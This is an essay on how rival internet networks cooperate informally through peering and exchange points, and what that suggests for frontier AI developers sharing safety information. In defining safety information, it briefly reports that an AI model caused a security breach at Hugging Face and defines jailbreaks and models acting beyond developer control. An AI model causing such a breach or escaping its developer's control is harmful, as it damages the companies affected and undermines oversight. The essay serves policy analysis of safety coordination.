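# Informal Cooperation Between Rival Internet Networks as a Model for Sharing AI Safety Information

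## How rival networks connect, and the comparison with AI developers

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Telephone and cable companies own many of them, and universities, governments and cloud-computing firms own others. The companies compete for customers, but each company's customers expect to reach everyone else's, so rivals have to carry each other's traffic. They mostly do this without written contracts, and their engineers warn one another of faults and attacks in a similarly informal way.

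Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have a related problem. Each learns things about its own models, such as accidents, weaknesses and dangerous abilities, that its rivals could use to prevent serious harm, but has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Network operators found a way to cooperate while competing. Whether AI developers could adopt it depends on how it works and why operators keep to it.

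### Transit, peering and exchange points

A weekly count posted to RIPE's *routing-wg*, a mailing list for network engineers, found 79,972 networks on 5 December 2026, of which 11,244 carried traffic for others. Each network, called an autonomous system, has its own identifying number, and its operator sets its own policy on how traffic enters and leaves.

Operators announce their addresses to the rest of the world through a shared protocol, the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026), an annual review from the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes how it works. A router, the machine that forwards traffic between networks, sends its neighbours a list of the address blocks it can reach. Each neighbour compares the entries with the routes it already holds. If a new route is better, the neighbour stores it and announces it to its own neighbours, naming itself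 as the next step on the path. When a route disappears, a withdrawal spreads the same way, and each router falls back on the best alternative it has stored. There is no master map, so each operator builds its own slightly different view of the internet from its neighbours' announcements.

Business decisions determine which neighbours an operator has and which routes they announce. Under a transit agreement, a customer pays a provider to carry its traffic to and from the whole internet. Under a peering agreement, two networks exchange traffic only for their own customers. According to the Internet Society's *Internet Interconnection* (2019), peering is usually settlement-free, meaning neither side pays the other.

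Suppose A and B are rival internet access providers in Nairobi around the year 2000. Both sell connections to homes and offices, and both buy transit from foreign carriers. When a customer of A emails a neighbour who uses B, the message leaves Kenya through A's carrier and comes back through B's, because A and B have no link between them. Both companies pay for the trip. Longwe (2012), in *Frontier bursting*, recalls working as network manager at one of Kenya's first providers and wondering why email to other local companies was slow. The messages were travelling to Europe, then to the United States, then on to Asia.

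Kende and Hurpy (2012), in *Assessment of the impact of Internet Exchange Points*, attribute this unplanned outcome to each provider calculating its own costs separately. Every provider needs an international link anyway, domestic lines may be expensive, and connecting directly to competitors takes a separate line for each one. Each provider therefore finds it cheaper to send local traffic abroad and back, which makes local traffic slow and costly for the whole city.

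If A and B peer, each announces its own customers' addresses to the other, and the email stays in Nairobi. B does not carry A's traffic to the rest of the internet, including to other networks that B peers with, so A still buys transit for that. Peering competes directly with transit for the traffic it does cover. *Blurring Boundaries* (Weller, 2012), a discussion paper for the International Telecommunication Union, describes operators adjusting the mix of the two until an extra unit of traffic costs about the same either way. In large markets at the time, transit cost around two dollars per megabit per month. An operator that fails to get a peering agreement can therefore usually buy transit instead, and the price of that transit roughly indicates what the agreement was worth.

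An exchange point is a facility where many networks plug into common switching equipment, so each needs only one link to reach all the others, rather than a separate line to each competitor. At the Hong Kong exchange in 2011, 144 participants had joined one common peering agreement, so 144 links connected 10,296 pairs of networks (*n* networks form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs). Internet Society (2020) calls peering at an exchange point public peering. Operators can also peer privately, over a direct connection.

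Nairobi's exchange opened in late November 2000. Two weeks later the Kenyan regulator ordered it closed and told Telkom Kenya, the monopoly telephone company, to disconnect the providers' links to it. Longwe reported the order to AfNOG, the mailing list of African network operators, and wrote that Telkom had been hostile from the start. The exchange survived, and by 2012, according to Kende and Hurpy, it had cut the average delay on local traffic from 200–600 milliseconds to 2–10 and was saving providers almost $1.5 million a year on international capacity. The Internet Society, which promotes exchange points, commissioned that study, but there is little reason to doubt that the exchange reduced delay and costs, since the alternative route crosses an ocean. In April 2026 the exchange had 125 member networks, according to the Internet Society's *Kenya Internet Exchange Point* page.

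### What an informal norm is

An informal norm is a shared expectation of conduct that the parties uphold themselves, without relying on courts or regulators. One example is restraint in route announcements. An operator can split one block of addresses into many small pieces and announce each piece separately. This gives it finer control over incoming traffic and can lower its transit bill, but every extra entry takes up expensive memory in other operators' routers. BGP does not prevent this. According to APNIC, "enlightened self-interest" keeps the number of entries down.

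The informal norm against unneeded subdivisions limits them only partly. In the December 2026 count on the RIPE list, the global routing table had 1,089,146 entries, of which an estimated 548,304 would remain without the unneeded subdivisions. About half the table is therefore there because some operators find it convenient. The system still works, which illustrates that people can break informal norms a good deal before anything collapses.

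Several other things resemble a norm and are easy to confuse with it.

A party to a contract can go to court over it. A handshake agreement, meaning a peering agreement with no written contract, may still count as a contract in some legal systems. For *Survey of Characteristics of Internet Carrier Interconnection Agreements*, Woodcock and Adhikari (2011) asked operators which country's law governed each of their agreements. In practice, though, transit customers expect to rely on a paid contract when something goes wrong, while peers expect to rely on terms that, as Weller puts it, everyone already understands.

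A technical standard specifies how two machines communicate. BGP fixes the form of an announcement, and a router that departs from it will fail to connect, so the standard needs little enforcement. It does not cover whether two companies should connect or how considerately they should use the connection.

Traffic exchange grew up "largely without regulation or central organisation", according to the OECD's *Internet Traffic Exchange*. The Nairobi closure is a reminder that operators had this freedom because governments, which can bind them by law without their agreement, mostly left them alone.

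Peering resembles a cartel in that both are private understandings among competitors who police themselves. Woodcock and Adhikari describe an attempted cartel in the mid-1990s, when some large carriers named themselves "tier-1", peered with one another, and nominally refused to peer with anybody else. Smaller networks responded by peering aggressively among themselves, and the market outside the group outgrew the market inside it. "Cartel" is the survey's word and not a court's, and the survey came from Packet Clearing House, which runs a network of its own and was hardly a neutral observer. Ordinary peering lowers costs for both networks and takes nothing from other providers' customers, whereas the tier-1 understanding was meant to make outsiders pay. Any group of AI developers will also face the question of who bears the burden of its rules, and the answer could have consequences under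 antitrust law, the law against agreements that restrict competition.

### Safety information, and three things people do with it

Safety information here means three kinds of knowledge that bear on severe harm.

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. For example, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

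A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone abuse or attack a model or its safeguards. The clearest example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The same flaw may affect several companies' models. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many outside researchers who find flaws tell no one or only one developer, so the other affected companies never hear of them.

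A *dangerous-capability finding* is evidence that a model can give serious help with severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack, or can act beyond its developer's control. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, its rival. The companies said that each of them, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods used to secure the internet. These flaws are mathematical and existed long before the models did, but this is a finding about AI because the models could help to find them. Both companies told the US government, restricted access to the results and withheld their methods. This kind of information is the hardest to share because a full account of the finding would help an attacker.

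Sharing such information is different from reporting it, though people often speak of the two as one activity. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit body of large AI developers that runs their voluntary information-sharing agreement, separated them in its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*.

*Information sharing* is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It runs in several directions, is usually voluntary, and aims to prevent future harm. *Incident reporting* is a formal, one-way notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria. A law or order normally requires it. *Incident response* is the real-time work of containing an incident and recovering from it, led by the affected company's technical, legal and security staff.

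The response to the Hugging Face breach was cooperative, and Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's part in it. Reporting was patchy. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, while California officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report. GovAI also notes that the EU rules do not require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

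The FMF wants near misses left mainly to voluntary channels, while GovAI wants mandatory reporting extended to them. The FMF argues that companies will tell one another less if what they share can trigger a duty to report. Its members would bear that duty, so its preference is unsurprising, and its brief supports the argument with reasoning about incentives but no worked example. The reasoning is still plausible. Informal norms are a candidate only for voluntary sharing, and no one proposes that they replace a legal duty to report.

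### The argument from analogy

The case for learning from network operators comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Certain conditions sustain informal cooperation among rival networks.
2. Frontier AI developers meet those conditions, or could be brought to meet them.
3. So similar norms could sustain the sharing of safety information among frontier AI developers.

The conditions, argued for later, are mutual gain, detection of breaches, a continuing relationship, a usable sanction and trusted membership. The conclusion is only that such norms are possible. Even if the argument is sound, it leaves open whether anybody will build them or how much they would prevent.

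Premise 1 could be wrong because something other than the listed conditions may explain why peering lasts. The evidence leans towards success, since a survey of peering agreements omits the deals that operators refused, and Woodcock and Adhikari had no independent record against which to check their volunteers' answers. Perhaps peering lasts because networks can always buy transit, so a dispute costs them money but seldom disconnects them. Or perhaps it lasts because governments tolerate it. In December 2000, the regulator ordered the Nairobi providers' exchange shut, even though the providers had plenty to gain from one another.

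The conditions might also be necessary without being enough. In that case AI developers could meet every one of them and still not cooperate.

Premise 2 looks more open to challenge. When A and B peer, both immediately save money and can measure the savings. A developer that tells its rivals about a jailbreak helps them at once, but gets nothing back until one of them shares something in return. It also takes a risk, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive edge. Developers have reason for such fears. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing share offerings, and had to persuade investors of their growth while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous. A frank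 account of a near miss would be awkward for a company in that position if it circulated.

Failures to cooperate are also harder to detect among AI developers than among networks. If network B stops delivering network A's traffic, A's customers complain within minutes. But if a developer withholds a finding about a dangerous capability, its rivals may never know the finding existed. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, the breached companies and government evaluators.

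The second half of the premise, "or could be brought to meet them", is easier to satisfy. The Nairobi providers, for example, did not at first have good reasons to connect to one another directly. A line to each competitor cost too much, so routing traffic through Europe made sense until somebody built an exchange where each provider needed only one link to reach the others.

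## Peering by handshake: what is agreed without a contract

Networks that meet at an internet exchange point rarely sign contracts with one another. The evidence comes mainly from Packet Clearing House, an organisation that supports exchange points. It surveyed network operators in 2011, 2016 and 2021, and each time more than 99% of the peering agreements they described had no written contract. But the figure is a share of agreements, so an agreement between two small-town providers counts as much as one between Google and a national telephone company.

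### The three surveys

For the 2011 survey, Woodcock and Adhikari asked for volunteers on the mailing lists of network operators' groups around the world. Each volunteer listed the networks it peered with and stated whether each agreement was in writing, whether both sides had the same terms, and which country's law applied. In *2016 Survey of Internet Carrier Interconnection Agreements*, Woodcock and Frigino (2016) repeated the questions and added one about IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. According to Woodcock and Frigino, the largest study before these two surveys covered sixteen agreements, all in the United States.

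| | 2011 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 142,210 | 1,935,822 |
| Networks | 4,331 | 10,794 |
| Countries | 96 | 148 |
| Written contracts | 698 | 1,347 |
| Share with no written contract | 99.51% | 99.93% |
| Share with the same terms for both sides | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| Agreements that both parties described | 1,032 | 477,755 |
| Share of those with matching answers | 99.52% | 98.71% |

The 2021 survey put the share of peering agreements with no written contract at 99.998%, or all but about one in 50,000. Woodcock (2021) invited suggestions for a 2026 round in the call for that survey, *PCH Peering Survey 2021*, but no results from one seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The Internet Society ran a peering survey in 2026, which Phokeer (2026) announced to North American operators in *Survey: Total Cost of Peering*, but it covered the cost of peering rather than contracts.

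The last two rows of the table show a check on data quality. When both parties to an agreement responded, the researchers compared their answers, since a mismatch would mean that somebody had misread the question or did not know the answer. In 2016 about 6,200 pairs disagreed about something, more than four times the number of written contracts in the entire dataset. Woodcock and Frigino attribute the extra disagreement to the new IPv6 question, and they are probably right. Even if every mismatch had concerned contracts, over 98% of the agreements in this check would still be informal. The broad finding therefore holds, though the exact percentages are less reliable.

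Korsbäck (2016), an engineer at the Nordic research network NORDUnet, counted 3,145 settlement-free sessions in the network's own records for Europe and the United States and found two written contracts, one on each continent. That is 0.06%, close to the 2016 survey's 0.07%.

The answers on governing law are harder to interpret because a handshake agreement has no document in which to name a country. Operators may have reported the law they would expect to apply. In 2011 every agreement came under the law of one party's own country. Networks in the United States and Canada nearly always got their own law, while Russian, Romanian and Ukrainian networks always accepted the other side's when they connected with a network outside those three countries. The pattern held in 2016, except that several agreements with Chinese networks used Hong Kong law. The 2021 form let operators leave the answer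 blank.

Packet Clearing House also had a policy purpose in running the survey. Woodcock told operators in 2021 that the earlier results had given regulators grounds for leaving interconnection alone, and that the practices of anyone who stayed out would "seem less normal" to policymakers. Operators with confidential contracts have a further reason not to respond, although Woodcock offered to work around non-disclosure agreements. Both could raise the reported share of informal agreements a little, but they could hardly account for it, since by Woodcock and Frigino's account the 2016 data included essentially all the major backbone providers.

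### What the parties take as agreed

Woodcock and Frigino summarise the common understanding between two networks that peer by handshake. The networks exchange only routes to their customers, use BGP to do so, and take reasonable care to help prevent abuse and crime. Operators publish more detailed terms in their peering policies, and Packet Clearing House's policy for its own network is fairly typical.

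Suppose A and B, the two Nairobi providers, peer on these terms. If A announced the routes it learned from its transit carrier as well as those to its customers, B's traffic to the rest of the world might start flowing through A's network, at A's expense.

A may send B only traffic for addresses that B is currently announcing. A may not "point default" at B, which means setting A's router to send B everything it has no specific route for, because B would then be giving A free transit. A also may not rewrite the next hop, the router address in an announcement to which traffic should go. Doing so could send a third network's traffic onto B's equipment, although B never agreed to connect with that network.

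The traffic A sends must also carry source addresses that A announces. Attackers forge source addresses to hide where a flood of traffic comes from, or to make other machines send their replies to a victim. Under BCP 38, a widely accepted guideline, each operator should block forged packets before they leave its network.

Each side's remaining duties are to run an operations centre around the clock, respond promptly to faults and attacks, and add capacity before the link fills up.

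These terms vary little from one operator to another. *General peering conditions*, the policy of the operator Zet, also prohibits default routes and tampering with the next hop, and requires cooperation on security incidents. This uniformity is a large part of why a handshake is enough, because an engineer who has peered with fifty networks already knows what the next one will expect.

### How an operator asks for peering

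A request to peer usually starts with PeeringDB, a free directory that operators have filled in themselves since 2004. According to Cybertelecom (2017), an entry shows where a network can connect, whom to contact, how willing it is to peer, and whether it requires a contract or a rough balance between traffic sent and received. *Peering Partner Recommendation for ISPs using Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the directory covered 30,504 networks in June 2024. Vegoda (2026), in *PeeringDB Shows that Automation Drives Network Interconnection Growth*, writes that some operators now refuse to peer with unlisted networks.

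Nobody compels operators to keep their entries accurate, and some parts of the directory are unreliable. For *Five Blind Men and the Internet*, Kirci, Mishra and Vanbever (2025) wanted the web addresses where exchange points publish their traffic figures. PeeringDB has a field for this, but it was so often empty or wrong that they spent several weeks checking every exchange's website by hand. The fields operators need to connect are probably more reliable, because an operator with a wrong contact address loses peers.

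The other network's peering policy comes next. Operators describe their policies as open, selective or restrictive, though DrPeering's *Peering Policy*, a guide for people who negotiate these connections, warns that the categories overlap. Packet Clearing House has an open policy and will connect with any network that behaves responsibly. By contrast, a Comcast policy quoted in the same guide required applicants to connect in at least four places across the United States, including one on each coast. The carrier Zayo (2022) offers companies that mainly send content a 30-day trial and may sell them a paid link if it then decides against free peering.

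If the policy looks promising, the operator contacts the other network. Packet Clearing House takes requests by email. Cloudflare, a large content-delivery company, has a web portal that uses the applicant's PeeringDB entry to set up sessions at public exchanges automatically. A network that exchanges more than 10 gigabits per second with Cloudflare in one place can ask for a private link instead. Once each side has entered the other's network number and router address, the two routers open a BGP session and exchange routes.

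A network that meets the published conditions still has no right to peer. Cloudflare's policy, dated December 2025, lets the company turn down any request and end any connection at any time, for any reason. The hosting company Vultr reserves much the same freedom, and will not sign a contract for public peering even if the other side wants one. Under a handshake agreement either party can end the connection, which is why networks can threaten to depeer in a dispute.

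### What the headline figure leaves out

Many networks skip the individual requests and use a route server, a machine at an exchange that collects routes from every participant and passes them to all the others. A network that opens one session with it peers with everyone who uses it, including networks that join years later. Huston (2017), in *NANOG 69*, was surprised that businesses would agree to peer with networks they could not yet identify, and wondered whether this kind of traffic still mattered much commercially.

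Route servers greatly increase the count because the surveys treat each resulting pair of networks as an agreement. The biggest such arrangement in 2016, at the Matrix exchange in Jakarta, joined just over a thousand networks, which makes more than half a million pairs, or at least a quarter of the survey's total. Between 2011 and 2016, the number of written contracts in the data nearly doubled, but their share fell because the number of informal agreements grew almost fourteenfold. Woodcock and Frigino attribute most of the growth in connections to multilateral peering.

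Contracts between pairs of networks also seem to have been becoming less common. In follow-up interviews with 35 networks, several respondents said that old contracts were expiring and nobody was renewing them, even as the connections they covered kept growing.

The surveys also exclude some paperwork. In 2021 an operator named Denis Fondras asked how to describe peering through a route server when he had an agreement with the exchange that owned it but none with the other participants. Woodcock replied that only a contract directly between the two peers counted. By that rule, a thousand networks could each sign an exchange's written rules and still count as having half a million handshake agreements among them. The rule is reasonable for finding out whether rivals make contracts with each other. But some of the trust that appears to rest on a handshake may rest on the exchange, which knows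 who its members are and has rules they have signed.

The form could cause other confusion. Thompson, a consultant for a Canadian network, asked how to enter "unknown" under written contracts. The question was about a written and signed agreement, so two operators who had settled their terms in detail by email would count as having a handshake agreement.

The more serious omission is traffic volume. In February 2016, in a thread called *PCH Peering Paper* on the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list, Jason Livingood of Comcast asked what share of traffic was covered by informal agreements. He suggested 50%, but admitted he had made the number up. Bedard (2016) pointed out that large content companies and access networks have written agreements even when neither pays the other, and doubted that the informal share was anywhere near 99%. Another engineer thought it was much closer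 to 99% than to 50%, but nobody had measurements.

Gilmore (2016) guessed that roughly 50 to 200 networks demand a contract from every network they peer with. About five are old backbone carriers, and the rest are broadband companies protecting a monopoly over their own customers. These networks receive so much of the internet's traffic that a significant part of it must cross contracted links. Yet Google, Netflix and Akamai, the three biggest sources of content, would all peer without a contract. Gilmore concluded that traffic volume alone does not make a contract necessary. Whether networks sign one seems to depend largely on whether one side is strong enough to insist.

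The limited evidence available suggests that the number of peering agreements is a poor guide to how traffic is distributed. Cardona (2011) analysed years of records from one exchange and found that a small fraction of the peering pairs carried most of the traffic, while most pairs exchanged very little. Private links are harder to study. *Peering market at a glance* (Luciani, 2026) describes large operators using them for their heaviest traffic and using public exchanges to reach everybody else. Kirci and colleagues added up the traffic at 472 exchanges but could include only the public part, because exchanges leave private links out of their statistics. Woodcock and Frigino list the relation between agreements and traffic as future work.

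### Where operators write contracts

Hannigan and Snijders (2017), in *Interconnection agreements at scale*, call it a myth that all interconnection rests on "a wink and a handshake". They argue that most traffic flows over private links, and that a company which depends on such a link needs more assurance than a handshake. Their example assumes that replacing lost capacity costs $2 per megabit per month. Losing one gigabit per second would then cost $2,000 a month, hardly enough to justify hiring a lawyer, while losing 500 gigabits per second would cost $1 million a month.

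The contracts they describe typically contain terms such as these:

- Each network announces all its routes, including those of its customers' customers, and filters what its customers announce.
- Neither may point default at the other, reset the next hop, or sell or give it to anyone else.
- Both run an operations centre around the clock and fix reported faults within a reasonable time.
- The parties add capacity once use of the link reaches 65%, measured over three months with the busiest 5% of readings left out.
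- They move from a public exchange to a private link once average use has stayed at 15% or more for about three months.
- They review capacity at least once a year.
- Each pays its own costs, and they split the fee for the cable between them.
- The delay to the other network's router stays below a set limit, such as five milliseconds. A longer delay suggests that the peer is not really present at that location.

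Lawyers add the length of the agreement, the country and court that will hear disputes, and usually a confidentiality clause.

The first three items are nearly the same as the handshake terms. The contract mostly adds numbers and deadlines. Under a handshake, B should upgrade a crowded link within a reasonable time, and if B delays, A can only complain or leave. A contract sets a deadline for the upgrade and can also protect the connection if another company buys B.

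Hannigan and Snijders do not actually contradict the surveys. They write that peering at exchange points usually happens by handshake "and should remain that way", because a contract there would be more trouble than it is worth. They also mention intermediate forms, such as emails and short memoranda of non-binding terms. Their account is weakest on evidence, since they offer no count of contracts and no data showing that most traffic uses private links, as they state. Luciani's account is consistent with that statement.

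Contracts aside, arranging a connection can take months. In *A Survey on the Current Internet Interconnection Practices*, Marcos, Chiesa and colleagues (2020) surveyed 106 operators in December 2017 and January 2018 about agreements between two networks. Finding a partner took hours or days for 78% of them. Discussing terms took days for 41% and weeks for another 24%. The whole process usually took weeks for 28% and months for 35%. Over half wanted it to go faster.

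The survey by Marcos and colleagues is a better guide to where engineers' time goes than to how many contracts exist. Only 11% of these operators said that the legal step did not apply to them, even though more than 99% of agreements are informal. The gap may arise partly because the survey left out route servers, where one session creates hundreds of agreements without any discussion. Its questions also seem to have covered paid connections, since 44% of respondents said they discussed billing. And it asked each operator about its average experience, so a company with a thousand quick handshakes and ten slow negotiations gave one answer.

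Most pairs of directly connected networks have no contract with each other. Most of those pairs meet through a route server at a public exchange, and many exchange so little traffic that losing one peer would barely matter. Operators use contracts for large private links, where a sudden loss would raise costs or slow service, and when a network with captive customers demands one. Some of the largest content companies peer without contracts anyway. The share of internet traffic exchanged without a contract is unknown.

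Frontier AI developers probably have more in common with the networks at the two ends of a large private link than with most handshake peers. There are only a few frontier developers, and a leaked safety finding could badly hurt any of them, whereas most handshake peers have very little at stake with each other.

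## Why rivals keep informal bargains

The cost of peering is mostly fixed, since a network pays about the same for a line to the exchange point, a port there, rack space and a router whether the link is full or nearly empty. Transit costs more as a network sends more traffic, so peering saves money only if the network can move enough traffic onto it.

### What peering saves

Norton, in *The Business Case for Peering*, uses European prices from late 2010. A provider far from the exchange pays $6,000 a month for the line, $2,000 for a port, $1,000 for half a rack and about $2,000 towards the router, or $11,000 in all. Transit costs $3.50 a month per megabit per second (Mbps). Dividing the fixed cost by the transit price gives the break-even traffic:

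$11,000 ÷ $3.50 = 3,143 Mbps

Peering costs $11,000 a month, so transit is cheaper for a network that can exchange less than about 3,140 Mbps with its peers. Above that, each extra Mbps saves $3.50 a month. Norton's rule of thumb is that only about 70% of a link's capacity is usable without losing data, so a 10-gigabit link carries at most 7,000 Mbps. Transit for that much traffic would cost $24,500 a month, so peering saves $13,500.

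Transit has become far cheaper since then. Boudreau (2026) reports in *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* that prices for 100-gigabit ports fell 17% a year across major cities between 2023 and 2026, and that the lowest offers are now $0.03 per Mbps. Exchanges still charge for ports, as shown in HKIX's *Charge Table* for Hong Kong, AMS-IX's *Pricing* for Amsterdam and FICIX's *Price list* for Finland. The Hong Kong transit price below is the median in TeleGeography's *IP Transit Pricing Trends in Asia*, and the other transit prices are Boudreau's. For simplicity, the calculation treats one euro as equal to one dollar.

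| Port | Monthly fee | Transit price per Mbps | Break-even traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 100 gigabits | $4,000 | $0.25 (median) | 16,000 Mbps |
| Finland, 100 gigabits | €400 | $0.03 (lowest anywhere) | 13,333 Mbps |
| Amsterdam, 100 gigabits | €3,240 | $0.03 (lowest anywhere) | 108,000 Mbps |
| Amsterdam, 400 gigabits | €6,615 | $0.08 (median, large US and European cities) | 82,688 Mbps |

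A 100-gigabit port carries at most 100,000 Mbps, so a network in Amsterdam that could get the cheapest transit would never recover the port fee. The fees also don't cover the line, the rack or the router. Adding Norton's 2010 figures for a local connection, which total $5,000, would raise the Hong Kong break-even from 16,000 to 36,000 Mbps.

The financial gain from peering varies a lot from place to place, and in some places it has nearly gone. In 2023 an operator in Houston, which has no major exchange, complained on the NANOG mailing list that a line to Dallas plus a port there cost nearly as much as transit. But several large content companies would peer privately in Houston for little more than the price of a cable. Operators also have other reasons to peer, such as the shorter delays and greater resilience that Luciani mentions.

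The saving explains why two networks connect, but not why they behave well afterwards. Suppose A and B peer in Hong Kong, and A sets its default route to B, sending B 10,000 Mbps of traffic meant for the rest of the internet. At the median transit price, A cuts its transit bill by up to $2,500 a month, and B pays to carry the traffic. B is unlikely to sue because they have no written contract.

### When a breach does not pay

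Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by breaking the bargain, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both break it than if both keep it. Let *T* be what a side gets by breaking the bargain while the other keeps it, *R* what each gets when both keep it, and *P* what each gets when both break it. Then *T* > *R* > *P*.

If A and B dealt with each other only once, both would cheat. But networks exchange traffic every day, so B can respond if A cheats. Suppose B cooperates until it notices A cheating and then never cooperates again. If A cheats, it gains *T* − *R* now but loses *R* − *P* in every later round.

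How much those later rounds matter depends on *d*, the weight A puts on the next round compared with this one. The round after next counts for *d*², and so on, so the whole future is worth *d*/(1 − *d*) rounds today. A breach does not pay if

*T* − *R* ≤ (*R* − *P*) × *d*/(1 − *d*), which rearranges to *d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

If *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, A gains two units once by cheating and loses two units in every later round. Cooperation holds if *d* is at least 2/4, or 0.5.

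B may not notice, however. If B detects each breach only with probability *q*, A's expected loss shrinks in proportion, and the threshold becomes

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/((*T* − *R*) + *q*(*R* − *P*)).

With the same payoffs and *q* = 0.2, this is 2/2.4, or about 0.83. If B catches only one breach in twenty, it rises to about 0.95. So poor detection can undo cooperation even between fairly patient parties who would both gain from it.

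The weight *d* combines patience with the chance that the relationship will continue. A company might value next month's money at 99% of this month's, but if there is a 50% chance that a buyer will take over the company and shut down its network before then, *d* is only about 0.5.

The formulas apply when there are two parties, the payoffs stay the same, neither party knows which round will be the last, and B never accuses A by mistake. If the parties knew which round was the last, both would cheat in it, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. If B sometimes made false accusations, permanent retaliation would eventually end even an honest partnership, which is one reason people usually complain before they retaliate. A high enough *d* makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two parties who each expect the other to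 cheat will both cheat, however patient they are.

### Steel mills that helped their competitors

Rivals also make informal bargains outside peering. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) studied American minimills, which make steel by melting scrap in electric furnaces. Of the roughly 40 companies that ran such mills, he interviewed managers at the four largest and at six others chosen at random. Managers at all ten said their companies routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some companies had trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

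An engineer with a problem would phone an engineer at another mill, who usually shared the answer if it was useful but not vital to their own mill, and expected help in return one day. The engineers didn't keep accounts, but they did keep track of who reciprocated. A manager at Chaparral said the company would not admit visitors from a mill that refused to admit Chaparral's people.

Von Hippel also asked each company whether it knew of any that behaved differently. Their answers led him to Quanex, which traded know-how with nobody and allowed no plant visits. Quanex said it had nothing to learn from the minimills, though some minimills disagreed. It also said its real competitors were makers of specialty steel, among whom secrecy was normal.

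The study explains the trading with a set of payoffs. Suppose two mills each know one useful technique that the other lacks. A technique is worth *v* to a mill when both know it, and *v* + *x* when only that mill does. If they trade, each has two shared techniques, worth 2*v*. If neither shares, each has *v* + *x*. A mill that learns the other's technique without sharing its own gets 2*v* + *x*.

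Putting these values into the first formula shows that *d* must be at least *x*/*v*. That means at least 0.5 if keeping a technique exclusive adds half of its shared value, and at least 0.9 if it adds 90%. If *x* is larger than *v*, both mills do better by keeping quiet, however patient they are.

Much industrial know-how has a low *x*. Von Hippel gives the example of a factory that made waferboard, a material like plywood, and had a machine that kept jamming. Competitors had found that controlling the moisture in the wood prevented the jams, and they told the factory's engineers when asked. The engineers could have worked this out themselves or kept clearing the machine by hand, so the competitors gave up very little.

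*x* can also change quickly. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel's students that they traded freely with rivals most of the time but stopped when an important government contract was coming up. A rival that lacked a technique could lose the contract because it had no time to rediscover the technique before the deadline. After the contract was awarded, the engineers traded the same information again. In *Trading and revealing information*, von Hippel describes oil geologists doing the same before companies compete for drilling leases. These accounts come from interviews and are not a systematic test, but they describe the same people stopping and resuming trade as the stakes changed.

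The steel engineers' norm allowed them to withhold vital know-how. One mill that usually shared its know-how kept a rolling technique to itself for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton from it. It lost the advantage when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated its sales department. The study is therefore good evidence that rivals will share information when they lose little by it, but much weaker evidence that they will give up a large advantage.

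### What engineers refused to share

Schrader tested this account on a larger sample in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms* (1990). In 1987 Schrader sent a questionnaire to 477 technical managers at American minimills and specialty steel companies, and 294 returned usable answers. Of those 294, 83% had given technical information to someone at another steel company in the previous year. This makes Quanex's claim about secrecy in specialty steel look doubtful, although the published percentages do not separate specialty steel companies from minimills.

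Half of the managers described the last request they had granted and half the last one they had refused, which gave the study 119 cases of sharing and 85 refusals to compare. Managers were more likely to help if they expected the other person to be more forthcoming in future, or if that person had a lot of technical knowledge to offer. They were less likely to help a direct competitor, to reveal something important to their own company, or to provide information the other person could not easily get elsewhere. Even so, about 29% of the information they gave went to likely competitors.

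Friendship did not significantly affect whether a manager granted a request, although it may have affected whom people asked. Schrader also found that managers were more willing to share information in areas where steel companies did not compete much, such as maintenance and compliance with safety and environmental rules. This result is less certain because it was statistically significant only after Schrader filled in missing answers with estimates.

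Managers at companies whose employees took part in this trading also rated their companies' economic success higher, at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.7 at companies that stayed out. Trading may have helped, but the causation could easily run the other way, because successful companies are more attractive trading partners.

The habit also existed outside America. *Informal Cooperation in the US and Germany* (Sattler and Schrader, 1998) compared 438 steel managers in the two countries and found that the Germans were in touch with colleagues at other companies more often. The habit varies by industry, however, and von Hippel found little or no trading among companies that shape powdered metals or among producers of klenow, an enzyme used in biology.

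### Sharing with everyone, and why it stops

Steel engineers chose whom to help, but in 1983 the economist Robert Allen described a more open practice, which Allen called collective invention. Between 1850 and 1875, ironmakers in the Cleveland district of England saved fuel by building taller furnaces and blowing hotter air into them. Some then published their designs and results, where any competitor could read them, including companies not yet in the business. Allen found this puzzling, since better-informed competitors should push prices down.

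Von Hippel suggests that the ironmakers may really have been trading, publishing what had lost its value and keeping the rest for people who had something to offer in return. This is plausible, but the written record would look much the same whether or not they were.

Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, offer a different solution. Suppose hand looms make cloth for ten cents a yard, which sets the market price, and two mills with power looms make it for six. One mill then finds an improvement that cuts its cost to five. As long as the two mills are too small to supply the whole market, the price stays near ten cents, and the first mill earns its extra cent even if the other copies the improvement. Once power looms have replaced hand looms and capacity is no longer scarce, the mills compete with each other, and a shared improvement only lowers the price.

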